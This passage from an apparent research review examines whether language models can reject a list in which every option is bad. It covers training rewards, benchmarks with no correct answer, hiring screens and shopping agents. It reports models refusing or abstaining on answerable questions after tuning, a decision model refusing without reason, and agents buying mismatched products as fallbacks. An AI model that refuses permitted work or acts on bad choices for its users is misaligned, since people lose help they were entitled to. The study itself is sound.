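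All three methods treat the model's failures as evidence that it should abstain, which can be wrong for lists. If an assistant finds the good quote one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that eight attempts will all miss it, and KARL's rule would then reward the assistant for rejecting a list that contains a good quote. A developer with matched lists can avoid this error by using each list's true label.

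Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen an answer that the assistant never gives. If the assistant rejects the list 1% of the time, fewer than 8% of groups of eight responses will include a rejection. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* describes this problem on open-ended questions, where the model said "I don't know" so rarely that the reward had nothing to reinforce. A short round of imitation training on written rejections should come before reinforcement learning.

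### When a poor group looks like a good one

Because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, it can undo a carefully chosen reward. It converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes that response's probability up or down:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge scores answers from −2 to 2 and anything above zero is acceptable. On the all-bad list, two answers recommend the crew and score −2, and two recommend the uninsured contractor and score −1. The mean is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. On the list with the $600 quote, all four answers pick that quote, but two give no reasons and score 1, while two explain the choice and score 2. The advantages are again −1, −1, +1 and +1, so training encourages the assistant to recommend the uninsured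 contractor as strongly as it encourages a well-explained good choice.

*RLP* (2025) works through a similar example with four negative rewards and defends such updates by arguing that they favour the least harmful response. That argument has some merit, because hiring the uninsured contractor is better than hiring the crew. But the update only moves probability among the bad recommendations, and the homeowner needs an answer that isn't in the group.

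Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, put a floor under the comparison. Their method subtracts the group mean or a fixed acceptance threshold, whichever is higher, so an unacceptable response never gets a positive advantage. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, add an imaginary response with the highest possible reward before calculating the mean and standard deviation. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, drop the comparison and give every right response +1 and every wrong one −1. Here is what each does in the example, leaving out the division by the standard deviation for CoRPO:

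| Method | All-bad list: −2, −2, −1, −1 | Good list: 1, 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| CoRPO, threshold at zero | −2, −2, −1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| NGRPO, top reward of 2 | −0.82, −0.82, −0.14, −0.14 | −1.22, −1.22, +0.82, +0.82 |
| Fixed +1 and −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 |

CoRPO suits this case best because it discourages all four bad answers and still prefers the better-explained good ones. NGRPO is less reliable with graded scores. If seven answers score −2 and one scores −1, NGRPO's imaginary response raises the mean only to −1.44, so the answer that scored −1 still gets a positive advantage.

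The floor has to be set at the right level, and Garg and colleagues leave open how to choose it. Their tests used a Qwen model that graded solutions to maths and coding problems. The model trained on code with the floor did better on maths than one trained with GRPO, and training on maths with the floor likewise led to better results on code.

### When every response is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score, and such groups are common. When each response is right with probability p, a group of G responses is entirely right or entirely wrong with probability

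p^G + (1 − p)^G

If an assistant rejects an all-bad list 1% of the time, four attempts at the same list will all be wrong 96% of the time. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on school maths problems, using groups of four answers. In 69% of groups, the answers were either all right or all wrong, and in 55% of all groups, they were all wrong.

Training with fixed advantages of +1 and −1 raised accuracy on the test from 25.5% to 73.8%, while a version of GRPO reached only 28.4%. The gap was much smaller with groups of eight answers, where fixed advantages reached 85.8% and GRPO 81.7%, because a larger group more often contains both right and wrong answers.

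Nan and colleagues are more wary of fixed advantages. When they gave wrong answers −1 and right ones only +0.1, training sometimes collapsed. They instead add an imaginary response, which gives four equally wrong answers an advantage of −0.5 each, and limit the size of negative updates. On a 30-problem maths competition, their method solved 60% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 53% for GRPO, a difference of only two problems. The balance between positive and negative advantages may explain why fixed values worked for one team and failed for the other, though the models and lengths of training also differed.

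Making four wrong answers less likely doesn't determine what the assistant will say instead. Nan and colleagues mention a method called LUFFY, which replaces one response in the group with an answer from a stronger model. For the homeowner, the developer could replace one answer with a written rejection of the options, so that the group includes the answer the assistant should learn. If the rejection scores 2 and the other three answers score −2, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58.

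Dynamic sampling, another common remedy, would make matters worse here. It is part of an algorithm called DAPO, and it discards uniform groups and generates more until it has mixed ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends it when the share of uniform groups keeps rising on a task that the developer can't make easier. With lists of options, dynamic sampling would discard the cases in which the assistant always recommends something bad.

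Small side rewards can also determine the advantage when every answer gets the same main reward. *EFRame* (2025) warns that wrong answers may then earn a positive advantage just for being short. Suppose all four answers score −1 and the shortest gets a bonus of 0.01. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +1.73. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found a related problem with scores from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, where the division magnified noise. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses.

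A lucky guess gets the same large push. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a single right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 when half the answers are right, and this can reward guessing when there are few possible answers. An assistant that says "none of these" without reading the quotes will sometimes give that single right answer. The matched list with the $600 quote penalises this habit.

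### How normalisation changes the threshold

Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo the developer's choice of penalty. Suppose an assistant has learned to reject most lists, and a group contains three rejections worth zero and one pick. If the pick is right and earns +4, its advantage is +1.73. If it is wrong and earns −1, its advantage is −1.73. These advantages are equal in size, so training favours picking only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.5, although the rewards of +4 and −1 set the threshold at 0.2. The assistant will learn to reject lists on which it has a 30% or 40% chance of being right, even though the developer wanted it to pick from them.

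*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any penalty once answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. A larger penalty reverses the error. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 4.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but normalisation again sets the threshold at 50%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the intended threshold.

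A model can learn to abstain on everything when answering everything would lose points on average. On an even mix of good and all-bad lists, always picking an option loses points if a right pick scores +1 and a wrong one −1, unless every pick on the good lists is right. If a right pick scores +4 instead, always picking usually gains points. Training on hard questions makes the model less likely to answer in general, even when questions are easy. Recovery is then slow because, if the model answers with probability p, the effects of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model are proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001.

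Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mix designed to meet that condition. On 500 questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, though the model still got 94–97% of them right when made to answer. When the researchers removed the reward from the harder questions, the median probability stayed at 1.000. Their reward didn't penalise abstaining on easy questions. Penalising an assistant for rejecting good lists should counteract the collapse, but they didn't test such a penalty.

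They suggest taking the decision to abstain out of training altogether. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term gives the model its best average score when its reported confidence matches its chance of being right, and the 2Y term rewards correct answers. Without the 2Y term, a model with a 30% chance of being right could score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold, and the system withholds any answer below it.

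With this reward, the small model's share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions, and its accuracy was 94%.

This design would suit lists well. The assistant would always name the best option and report the chance that it is acceptable, and the system would reject the list if that chance were too low. The named option could serve as the conditional ranking. When every option is bad, the assistant receives a reward of 1 for reporting a chance of zero but only 0.19 for reporting 0.9, so it is rewarded for recognising that nothing is good. The developer could also set a higher threshold for medical choices than for films without retraining, whereas a model trained with a fixed penalty has only one operating point, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence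 Targets* (2026) notes. However, Che and colleagues tested short factual questions and read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is still uncertain whether an assistant could learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

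## Tests in which no listed answer is correct

Researchers can easily test whether a model can reject a whole list by removing the right answer from a multiple-choice exam question and asking the model to choose from the remaining options. If the model still picks one, it has made an invalid forced choice. Unlike the homeowner's decision, this test doesn't require anyone to estimate what waiting or searching further is worth, because a wrong answer is wrong whatever the alternatives.

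How often models pass depends on the way out they have:

- Explicit option: the list includes "None of the above", which is now the right choice.
- Permission: the list contains only wrong answers, but the instructions allow the model to reply "none" or abstain.
- No exit: the model sees only wrong answers and the usual request to choose one.

The homeowner offers no exit when she lists three quotes and asks for a ranking.

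Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, gave the same models all three versions, using questions about videos. On one benchmark, the models got this share of the original questions right and rejected this share of the lists without a right answer:

| Model | Original questions right | Rejected, explicit option | Rejected, permission | Rejected, no exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
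| InternVL3 8B | 79% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75% | 21% | 23% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 61% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 31% | 28% | 1% |

Some of these failures occurred because a model that couldn't answer the original question can't tell that the right answer is gone. But these models got about two-thirds or more of the original questions right and still rejected almost no lists when rejection wasn't offered as a choice. InternVL3, the most accurate of the four at picking answers, was the worst at rejecting lists.

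On a second benchmark, the researchers told Qwen3-VL to check each option against the video before answering. This raised the share of lists it rejected from 17% to 48% when the list included an explicit option to reject the others, and from 16% to 50% when the model was told it could reject them all. With neither, the share rose from 0.7% to only 4.4%. Showing models more frames of each video made them more accurate on the original questions but less likely to reject a list with no correct answer, perhaps because more frames make it easier to find something that matches one of the options.

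### A bias against "none of the above"

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) point out that a model can choose well from a list by weighing the options against each other. To test whether it could also judge each option on its own, they replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", which was correct whenever the option it replaced had been. Accuracy fell sharply. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help.

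The same model did much better when it was given one proposed answer at a time and had to label it true or false. The probabilities it assigned then mostly matched how often the answers were right. It could judge a single answer reasonably well, but it didn't seem to use that judgement when choosing from a list.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, ruled out ignorance as the main reason models pick a wrong option. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, then replaced the right answer with "None of the above". On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o chose "none" 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B only 23%. With worked examples, GPT-4o chose it 69% of the time, but when no such option was listed and it was allowed to say "no answer", it did so only 60% of the time.

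The researchers suggest that models pick the least incorrect option without considering the others false. When Llama 3 70B was given the options one at a time, it accepted 97% of the right answers but also 58% of the wrong ones. A model that accepts wrong answers this often will struggle to reject a whole list, because it has to reject every option on it. GPT-4o rejected single wrong answers 73% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would reject all three wrong answers to a question 39% of the time (0.73³). It did better than that, so its mistakes may cluster on certain questions, or presenting the options together may help.

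Larger studies found the same weakness. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models before running the training experiment that doubled one model's accuracy when "none" was right. The models' average accuracy was 74% on ordinary questions, 67% when "none" replaced a wrong answer and 35% when it replaced the right one. When "none" was right, a small Llama model chose it 32% of the time if it was worded "None of the above" but only 13% of the time if it was worded "Answer not found."

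Accuracy fell much less in mathematics than in business ethics. Tam and colleagues think this is because a model can calculate an answer before looking for it in the list, whereas an ethics question requires it to weigh the options. But a model that calculates first can still choose a wrong option. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that redo a calculation until it matches a listed number. This kind of failure appeared in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's.

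Models also favor familiar names. In a test from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was right only 3.2% of the time when the answer was "None of the Above". It usually picked a well-known name instead.

Models that reason at length before answering seem to lose less accuracy on such questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer to each of 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. On those 68, accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model. It fell from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model.

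### Two wrong sums and an order to choose

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, made it harder for models to decline. They asked questions such as "What is 59 + 63?", offered 117 and 123, and told the model to respond solely with A or B. Their test used additions of numbers with one to three digits, 400 questions from MMLU and 200 medical questions. Each question came with one of three levels of instruction:

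- Easy: the prompt warns that the answer may not be among the options.
- Standard: the prompt adds nothing.
- Hard: the prompt says that the model must choose exactly one option.

A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the right answer itself. In a control version, one of the two options was correct. These are some of the results for addition, from August and September 2024:

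| Model | Control | Easy | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95% | 100% | 43% | 92% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, tuned | 89% | 53% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 100% | 49% | 41% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 92% | 95% |
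| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 86% | 30% | 12% | 43% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, tuned further | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do every sum, but whether it rejected the options depended almost entirely on whether it was given a one-sentence warning. Models were no more careful with medical questions.

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, often rejected more pairs of wrong answers than their tuned versions. DeepSeekMath was the exception. Instruction tuning made it much worse, but it rejected every pair after a further stage that the researchers class as training on human preferences. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B did better than the tuned version on addition but not on MMLU. Size also helped. Llama 3.1 8B never rejected a pair of wrong sums, while the 70B version rejected 60% at the standard level.

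Góral and colleagues conclude that tuning can weaken a model's judgement, but some of the base models' advantage may come from ignoring instructions. To pass, a model had to disobey "Respond solely with A or B", and base models haven't learned to obey instructions. In one of the paper's examples, where the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, the base version of Qwen2-Math wrote that 122 wasn't one of the options, then went on making up sums and answering them.

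Two further tests support this reading. In one, dropping the instruction to answer only A or B raised the share of lists rejected from 9% to 84% at the standard level. In the other, the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, and arithmetic errors are very unlikely to explain those choices.

The percentages depend a lot on wording. Averaged over six ways of saying "Respond solely with A or B", Llama 3.1 405B rejected 80% of pairs, compared with 43% for the original phrase. It also rejected far more pairs when told it must choose one than when told nothing, which is hard to explain as obedience to the instruction.

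### Tuning can also make models reject too much

Tuning can also push models away from answering. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third choice to true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. Three recent small models, including GPT-5.4-nano, chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect. This tendency emerged with instruction tuning and was weaker in larger models. The added choice made little difference on questions with four options.

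Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered these questions, because they got about 66% of them right once "Unknown" was removed as an option. But guessing alone gets about half of true-or-false questions right. If the models could work out a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is about a third. Many of the other abstentions could therefore reflect real uncertainty.

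Preference training can make a model much more likely to choose an abstention option. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) reports adding "Cannot be determined" to three sets of multiple-choice questions on which that answer was never right. On a science test, SmolLM2, a small model, went from choosing it on 7% of questions to 87% after one run of direct preference optimisation. After that training, adding the option lowered the model's accuracy by 49 points.

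Other kinds of tuning have the opposite effect. Ling and colleagues cite a result from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions without definite answers, in which abstention performance dropped 24% after fine-tuning. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger or more heavily tuned models were not consistently better on unanswerable questions, although a model with only 3 billion parameters did well after being trained to handle them. The effect of tuning seems to depend on what is rewarded in training and whether the test includes a way to decline.

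### Do models learn the habit from people?

People also pick from lists of wrong answers. Góral and colleagues recruited 50 people through social media and gave them 30 addition problems, each with two options. In three of the problems, both options were wrong. Participants typed their answers into a text box, so they could write the correct sum or object to the question. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary questions, but 14 of the 50 missed all three trick questions.

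The reported average of 2.02 trick questions right out of three is inconsistent with the other figures. Fourteen people got none right and 15 missed only one, so even if the remaining 21 got all three, the average would be only 1.86. The researchers also say that over 80% of participants struggled with invalid options, but that figure appears to count everyone except the eight who got all 30 questions right, so it may include people who only slipped on an ordinary sum. The safest conclusion is that a substantial minority of people chose a wrong answer to an easy sum when they could have written the right one.

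The researchers suspect that labellers behave similarly and pass the habit on to models. They used GPT-4o to find the mathematical questions in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences, and checked a random sample of 50. In over 40% of the sample, the labeller had preferred a wrong response.

Their printed examples show two different problems. In one, the labeller mistakenly preferred 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9. In another, the user asks for z if 23z + 3 = 10. The answer is 7/23, or about 0.3, but the two responses give 0.7 and 2.6. The labeller could only say which was better, and chose 0.7, which is at least closer. The 40% figure counts both kinds of case, and it comes from a small sample of mathematical questions in a dataset that also covers many other subjects.

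The link from labellers to models is a hypothesis, because Góral and colleagues didn't train a model on corrected preferences to see whether it rejected more lists. They point out that Meta let labellers write their own answers when training Llama 3, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did well. But the smallest Llama 3.1 model never rejected a pair of wrong sums.

### Newer models on questions they can solve

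Kim and Jung published the most careful recent test in October 2026. They started with 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions and excluded 119 that had faulty labels or a second right answer, leaving 1,118. One excluded question asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The labelled answer is 1:04, but the options also include 15:60, which is the same ratio.

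Besides the +4, −1 and 0 scoring rule, the prompt told the model to abstain if no option was correct. To separate ignorance from a failure to reject, they looked at questions that each model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts with the right answer on the list. They call this correct-conditioned analysis. Invalid forced choices remained:

| Model | Original questions right | Invalid forced choices on reliably solved questions |
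|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

For GPT-5, 10.2% is about 110 of the 1,080 questions it solved reliably. The figure would have been 13.5% without the exclusions, so faulty questions can make models look worse than they are. Each model has its own set of reliably solved questions, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and ran at a low reasoning setting, so newer models at higher settings may do better.

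The size of the penalty hardly mattered for any of the six models tested with different penalties. The wording of the instruction mattered more:

| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |

Telling a model to abstain if unsure helped little, and GPT-4.1-mini did worse with that instruction. The models could solve these questions, so they had little reason to be unsure. They needed a warning that the list might contain no correct answer, because rejecting a list is different from abstaining for lack of knowledge.

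Two of GPT-5-mini's failures show how this happens. In one, it calculated that an infinite series adds up to about 1.58198. The correct option, 1.581, had been removed from the list, so it chose 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it found that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 wasn't listed. It then chose 6, the answer to a similar, better-known problem, because it assumed the question must have meant that one.

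The second failure makes some sense. Exam questions sometimes contain misprints, and a student who spots one may reasonably guess what the examiner meant. Under the +4 and −1 rule, guessing raises the expected score if the guess has more than a one-in-five chance of being right. But the prompt also said to abstain if no option was correct, and GPT-5-mini had just worked out that none was. Roofing quotes have no examiner whose intended answer could be guessed, so the same reasoning can't justify picking a bad one.

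Mathematics tests may also make the models look better than they would on other subjects. In a set of 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini made invalid forced choices on 42.2% of the ones it had reliably solved. Kim and Jung warn against comparing this directly with the mathematics result, because the two question sets also differ in size and number of options, but Tam and colleagues found a similar contrast between mathematics and other subjects.

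The test doesn't measure how often models reject lists that contain a correct answer. Models could abstain only when the right answer was missing, so a model that abstained whenever it could would have made no invalid forced choices. A fuller test would also let models abstain on the original questions and count how often they did.

### Models that only return probabilities

Some businesses now use decision models, which return a probability for each choice instead of writing an answer. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three of them in October 2026: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Part of the study used lists with no correct choice plus "none of the above". The models chose "none" this often:

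| Choices listed | Jev | d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random software tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages of text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages related to the question but not supporting its answer | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of a human rights convention, none violated | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The models often chose "none of the above" when the choices had nothing to do with the question, but much less often when every choice looked relevant. A single "none of the above" score can therefore be misleading unless readers know how plausible the wrong options were.

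Without the extra choice, the models' probabilities still had to add up to 1, so, like comparisons, they couldn't show that every choice was bad. On human rights cases in which no article had been violated, the top article got an average probability of 0.83 to 0.87. A company that acted on any choice with a probability above 0.8 could well have acted on many of these wrong answers.

Researchers can avoid this constraint by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each choice, as Kadavath and colleagues did with true-or-false questions. But Munot found that the resulting probabilities weren't very accurate on lists with several right choices. Probabilities of at least 0.1 differed from the true frequency by 8 to 18 percentage points on average.

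GPT-6 Luna Decisions also sometimes refused to answer without giving a reason. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices and about 4% of everything else. Munot sent one refused request again with small changes, and the model answered when the list included "none of the above" or a passage that fitted. Its refusals may therefore be a crude way of rejecting the list, but software that receives one can't determine whether the choices were bad or something else was wrong.

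### Options that are poor but not false

1.618 is the wrong value for the series, but a plank 1.618 metres long might be close enough to the 1.582 metres required, depending on what it is for. The homeowner's quotes are more like the plank. Whether the expensive one is acceptable depends on her alternatives, such as the tarpaulin or the other roofers, and on how much she wants the job done.

Failing these tests is therefore more informative than passing them. A model that works out the right answer but still picks a wrong one because it was prompted to choose may well also pick a quote that it can identify as bad. A model that passes has shown that it can detect when a known answer is missing, but not that it can estimate what a roof should cost or what waiting is worth.

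The researchers also removed the cases most like hers. Kim and Jung dropped questions with a plausible second answer, Bedi's clinician rejected 32 of the 100 medical questions, and Tam and colleagues excluded a whole set of moral scenarios as too subjective. They were right to, because otherwise they might have marked a sensible choice as an error. But users' lists often include options that are nearly good enough.

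The human rights cases are probably the closest match in these studies to the question of when an assistant should say that every option is bad. Choosing "none" in these cases means deciding that the facts don't amount to a violation of any listed article, even though several may seem relevant. All three decision models did poorly, but they don't write out their reasoning, and an assistant that weighed the articles one by one might do better.

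Góral and colleagues also tried 50 questions on which both options were dangerous or plainly bad. One question was how to use household bleach, and the options were to leave the container open indoors or to mix the bleach with ammonia. GPT-4o rejected both options on 88% of these questions at the standard level, though it had rejected none of the wrong sums. Even when told that it must choose one, it rejected both on 68%. Safety training probably explains much of the difference, so the result may not extend to options that are merely poor value, such as the expensive roofer's quote, which is neither false nor dangerous and is only $200 worse than waiting.

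In Tam and colleagues' explanation, mathematics is easier because a model can calculate the answer first and then check the options against it. An assistant could likewise work out what a sound repair should cost before it compares the quotes, so that its standard doesn't come from the list.

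## Tests in hiring, shopping and moral choices

A recruiter choosing whom to interview, or a shopper deciding whether to accept a near match, is in much the same position as the homeowner. Neither can calculate the right answer, which depends on what happens if they turn everything down. Researchers have tested models on such choices, but the tests usually measure something close to rejecting every option rather than rejection itself.

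### Hiring

In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) had nine models play a recruiter at a large Chinese technology company. Each model read nine candidates' completed personality questionnaires, one at a time, and rated each candidate "Strongly Recommend", "Recommend with Reservations" or "Not Recommended". None of the 81 verdicts was "Not Recommended", and GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate.

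The verdicts don't show that the models are unable to reject candidates, because Fu and Shi had no evidence that any of the candidates deserved rejection. Language models had filled in eight of the nine questionnaires, with instructions that described what recruiters look for and told them to aim for a strong recommendation. The ninth contained the reference answers. The middle verdict was also easy to justify, because it only meant that a further interview should explore some risks, which a recruiter could say about almost anyone after reading a personality test.

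A better test includes candidates who should fail. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, had a language model write interview answers for jobs in software, customer support and operations. A third described good practice, a third bad practice, and a third left out information needed to judge. The AI interviewer could advance the candidate, reject them, or defer. It should reject a programmer who says he never tests his code, and defer on one who doesn't mention testing.

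Alsayed compared several ways of reaching a verdict on a final set of 216 answers:

| Method | Firm verdicts | Disagreed with the reference, among firm verdicts | Firm and in agreement, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each criterion from 1 to 4 | 154 | 1.9% | 70% |
| Classify evidence as good, bad or missing | 200 | 4.5% | 88% |
| Classify evidence, check quotations and compare rewordings | 184 | 3.8% | 82% |

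Scoring had the lowest error rate but left the most answers undecided. Some of those deferrals were right, since the reference verdict was to defer on 22 answers, but an error rate means little without the number of decisions it is based on.

The interviewer that classified evidence gave firm verdicts on 70 of the 72 answers describing bad practice, and it never advanced one whose reference verdict was a fail. All six of its unjustified advances came from answers with missing information. AI also produced most of the reference verdicts, so the figures are weak evidence of accuracy. They do suggest that a model will reject an answer with an obvious fault if its instructions distinguish faults from missing information.

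Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested ties rather than rejection. They took real job advertisements and had models write a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. For equal pairs, they reworded the same résumé and added different signs of race and gender, such as names. The screening model could pick a candidate or abstain, and it should have abstained on equal pairs. These are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

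| Model | Picked the better candidate | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |

Both candidates in an equal pair met every requirement, so abstaining meant that either would do, and advising the employer to interview neither would have been wrong. The study therefore doesn't show whether models can reject two unqualified candidates, but its method could easily be extended to test this by pairing two weakened résumés, each missing something the job requires.

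Llama 3.3 70B did well on equal pairs partly because it abstained so readily, so its score on those pairs alone is misleading. On résumés adapted from real ones, it abstained on 98% of equal pairs but picked the better candidate in only 43% of unequal pairs. For the median model in the study, 93% of the errors on unequal pairs were needless abstentions.

### Shopping

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from ByteDance, pairs ordinary shopping questions with products that people checked against every requirement. For one question about a gaming mouse, only three of 34 candidates qualified. Each of these questions has a qualifying product, so an assistant that answers "nothing fits" is always wrong. A test of rejection would instead use questions where no product meets the user's requirements. The benchmark's 48 safety questions come closer to this, because experts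 built a hazard into each one and the assistant has to warn the user or suggest something safer.

The mouse question could test whether an assistant rejects every option if someone removed the three good mice and kept the 31 near misses. The assistant would have to be limited to that list or a fixed catalogue, since the good mice would still be on sale elsewhere. On the open web, an assistant would also have trouble knowing that nothing fits. GPT-5.2 scored about 18% on the benchmark, and a model that misses so many suitable products can't treat an unsuccessful search as proof that none exist.

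Shopping agents search and buy on the user's behalf, so they can also act on a bad choice. Two research teams gave agents opposite instructions for WebShop, a simulated online shop. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent ten steps. For the first six, it could buy only a product that met every requirement. From the seventh, it had to buy the best "sub-optimal" product it had found, such as the right item in the wrong flavour. In *SkillBrew*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2026) compiled written advice for agents from their past attempts, including the rule "Do not click Buy as a default fallback when stuck".

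The two instructions conflict, but both help an agent score well on WebShop, which gives a purchase between 0 and 1 point depending on how well it matches the request. An agent about to run out of steps can't lose points by buying something, so Guan's rule makes sense then. Hu's rule makes sense earlier in the search, because buying ends the episode and gives up the chance of a full point. Neither rule accounts for the possibility that the shopper would rather buy nothing.

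In an example of this scoring from Guan and colleagues, the user wanted a box of individually wrapped chocolate cereal bars. Two agents bought a pack of white-chocolate candy bars and earned 0.33 points, and another bought protein bars and earned 0.07. A real shopper would probably have preferred that the agents buy nothing.

Lowering the standard as the search runs out is sensible, but as with the roofing quotes, it should never drop below the value of turning everything down. Guan's agent has no such minimum, and it can't report that nothing fits because its only actions are searching and clicking. A better shopping test would let the agent end by reporting that nothing fits, and would deduct points for purchases the user would want to return.

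With a small Qwen model, Hu's agent, which has a bank of advice, bought a fully matching product in 38.4% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for a standard agent without the bank. But the bank contains many other rules, so the improvement can't be credited to the rule against fallback purchases.

### Moral dilemmas

Sometimes the best answer to a hard choice isn't among the options given, but an assistant can also propose something else to avoid choosing. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,000 everyday dilemmas written in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer's products are poisoning the local water and a ban is coming, but his father, customers and rival dealers all oppose a switch to safer products. Eight models gave open-ended answers about what they would do, and two judge models matched each answer to any of four prepared courses of action that it fitted.

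Between 0.5% and 1.5% of each model's answers matched none of the four actions. The researchers read 100 of these answers. In 62, the model referred the user to an institution, such as the police or the courts. The other 38 offered moral principles but nothing specific enough to act on. The models never saw the four actions, so they weren't rejecting them. Still, the sample shows that an unlisted answer isn't necessarily a good one.

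Hao and colleagues interpret the 62 referrals as a way to avoid risk and pass on responsibility. That seems too harsh as a general rule, because someone whose neighbours are drinking poisoned water may well need to call the authorities. A referral is useful if the institution can solve the problem and the user knows what to do in the meantime. For the homeowner, "consult a professional" is empty advice, since she has already consulted three. Telling her where to find a list of licensed roofers would help.

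Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested both whether models choose alternatives and whether they can write good ones. They took 307 dilemmas with two options each and added two more. One was a compromise that kept something from each side, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a person the original options had ignored. People wrote the additions for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the rest. People and 15 models then chose among the four options. They left the original pair this often:

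| Who chose | Additions written by people | Additions written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
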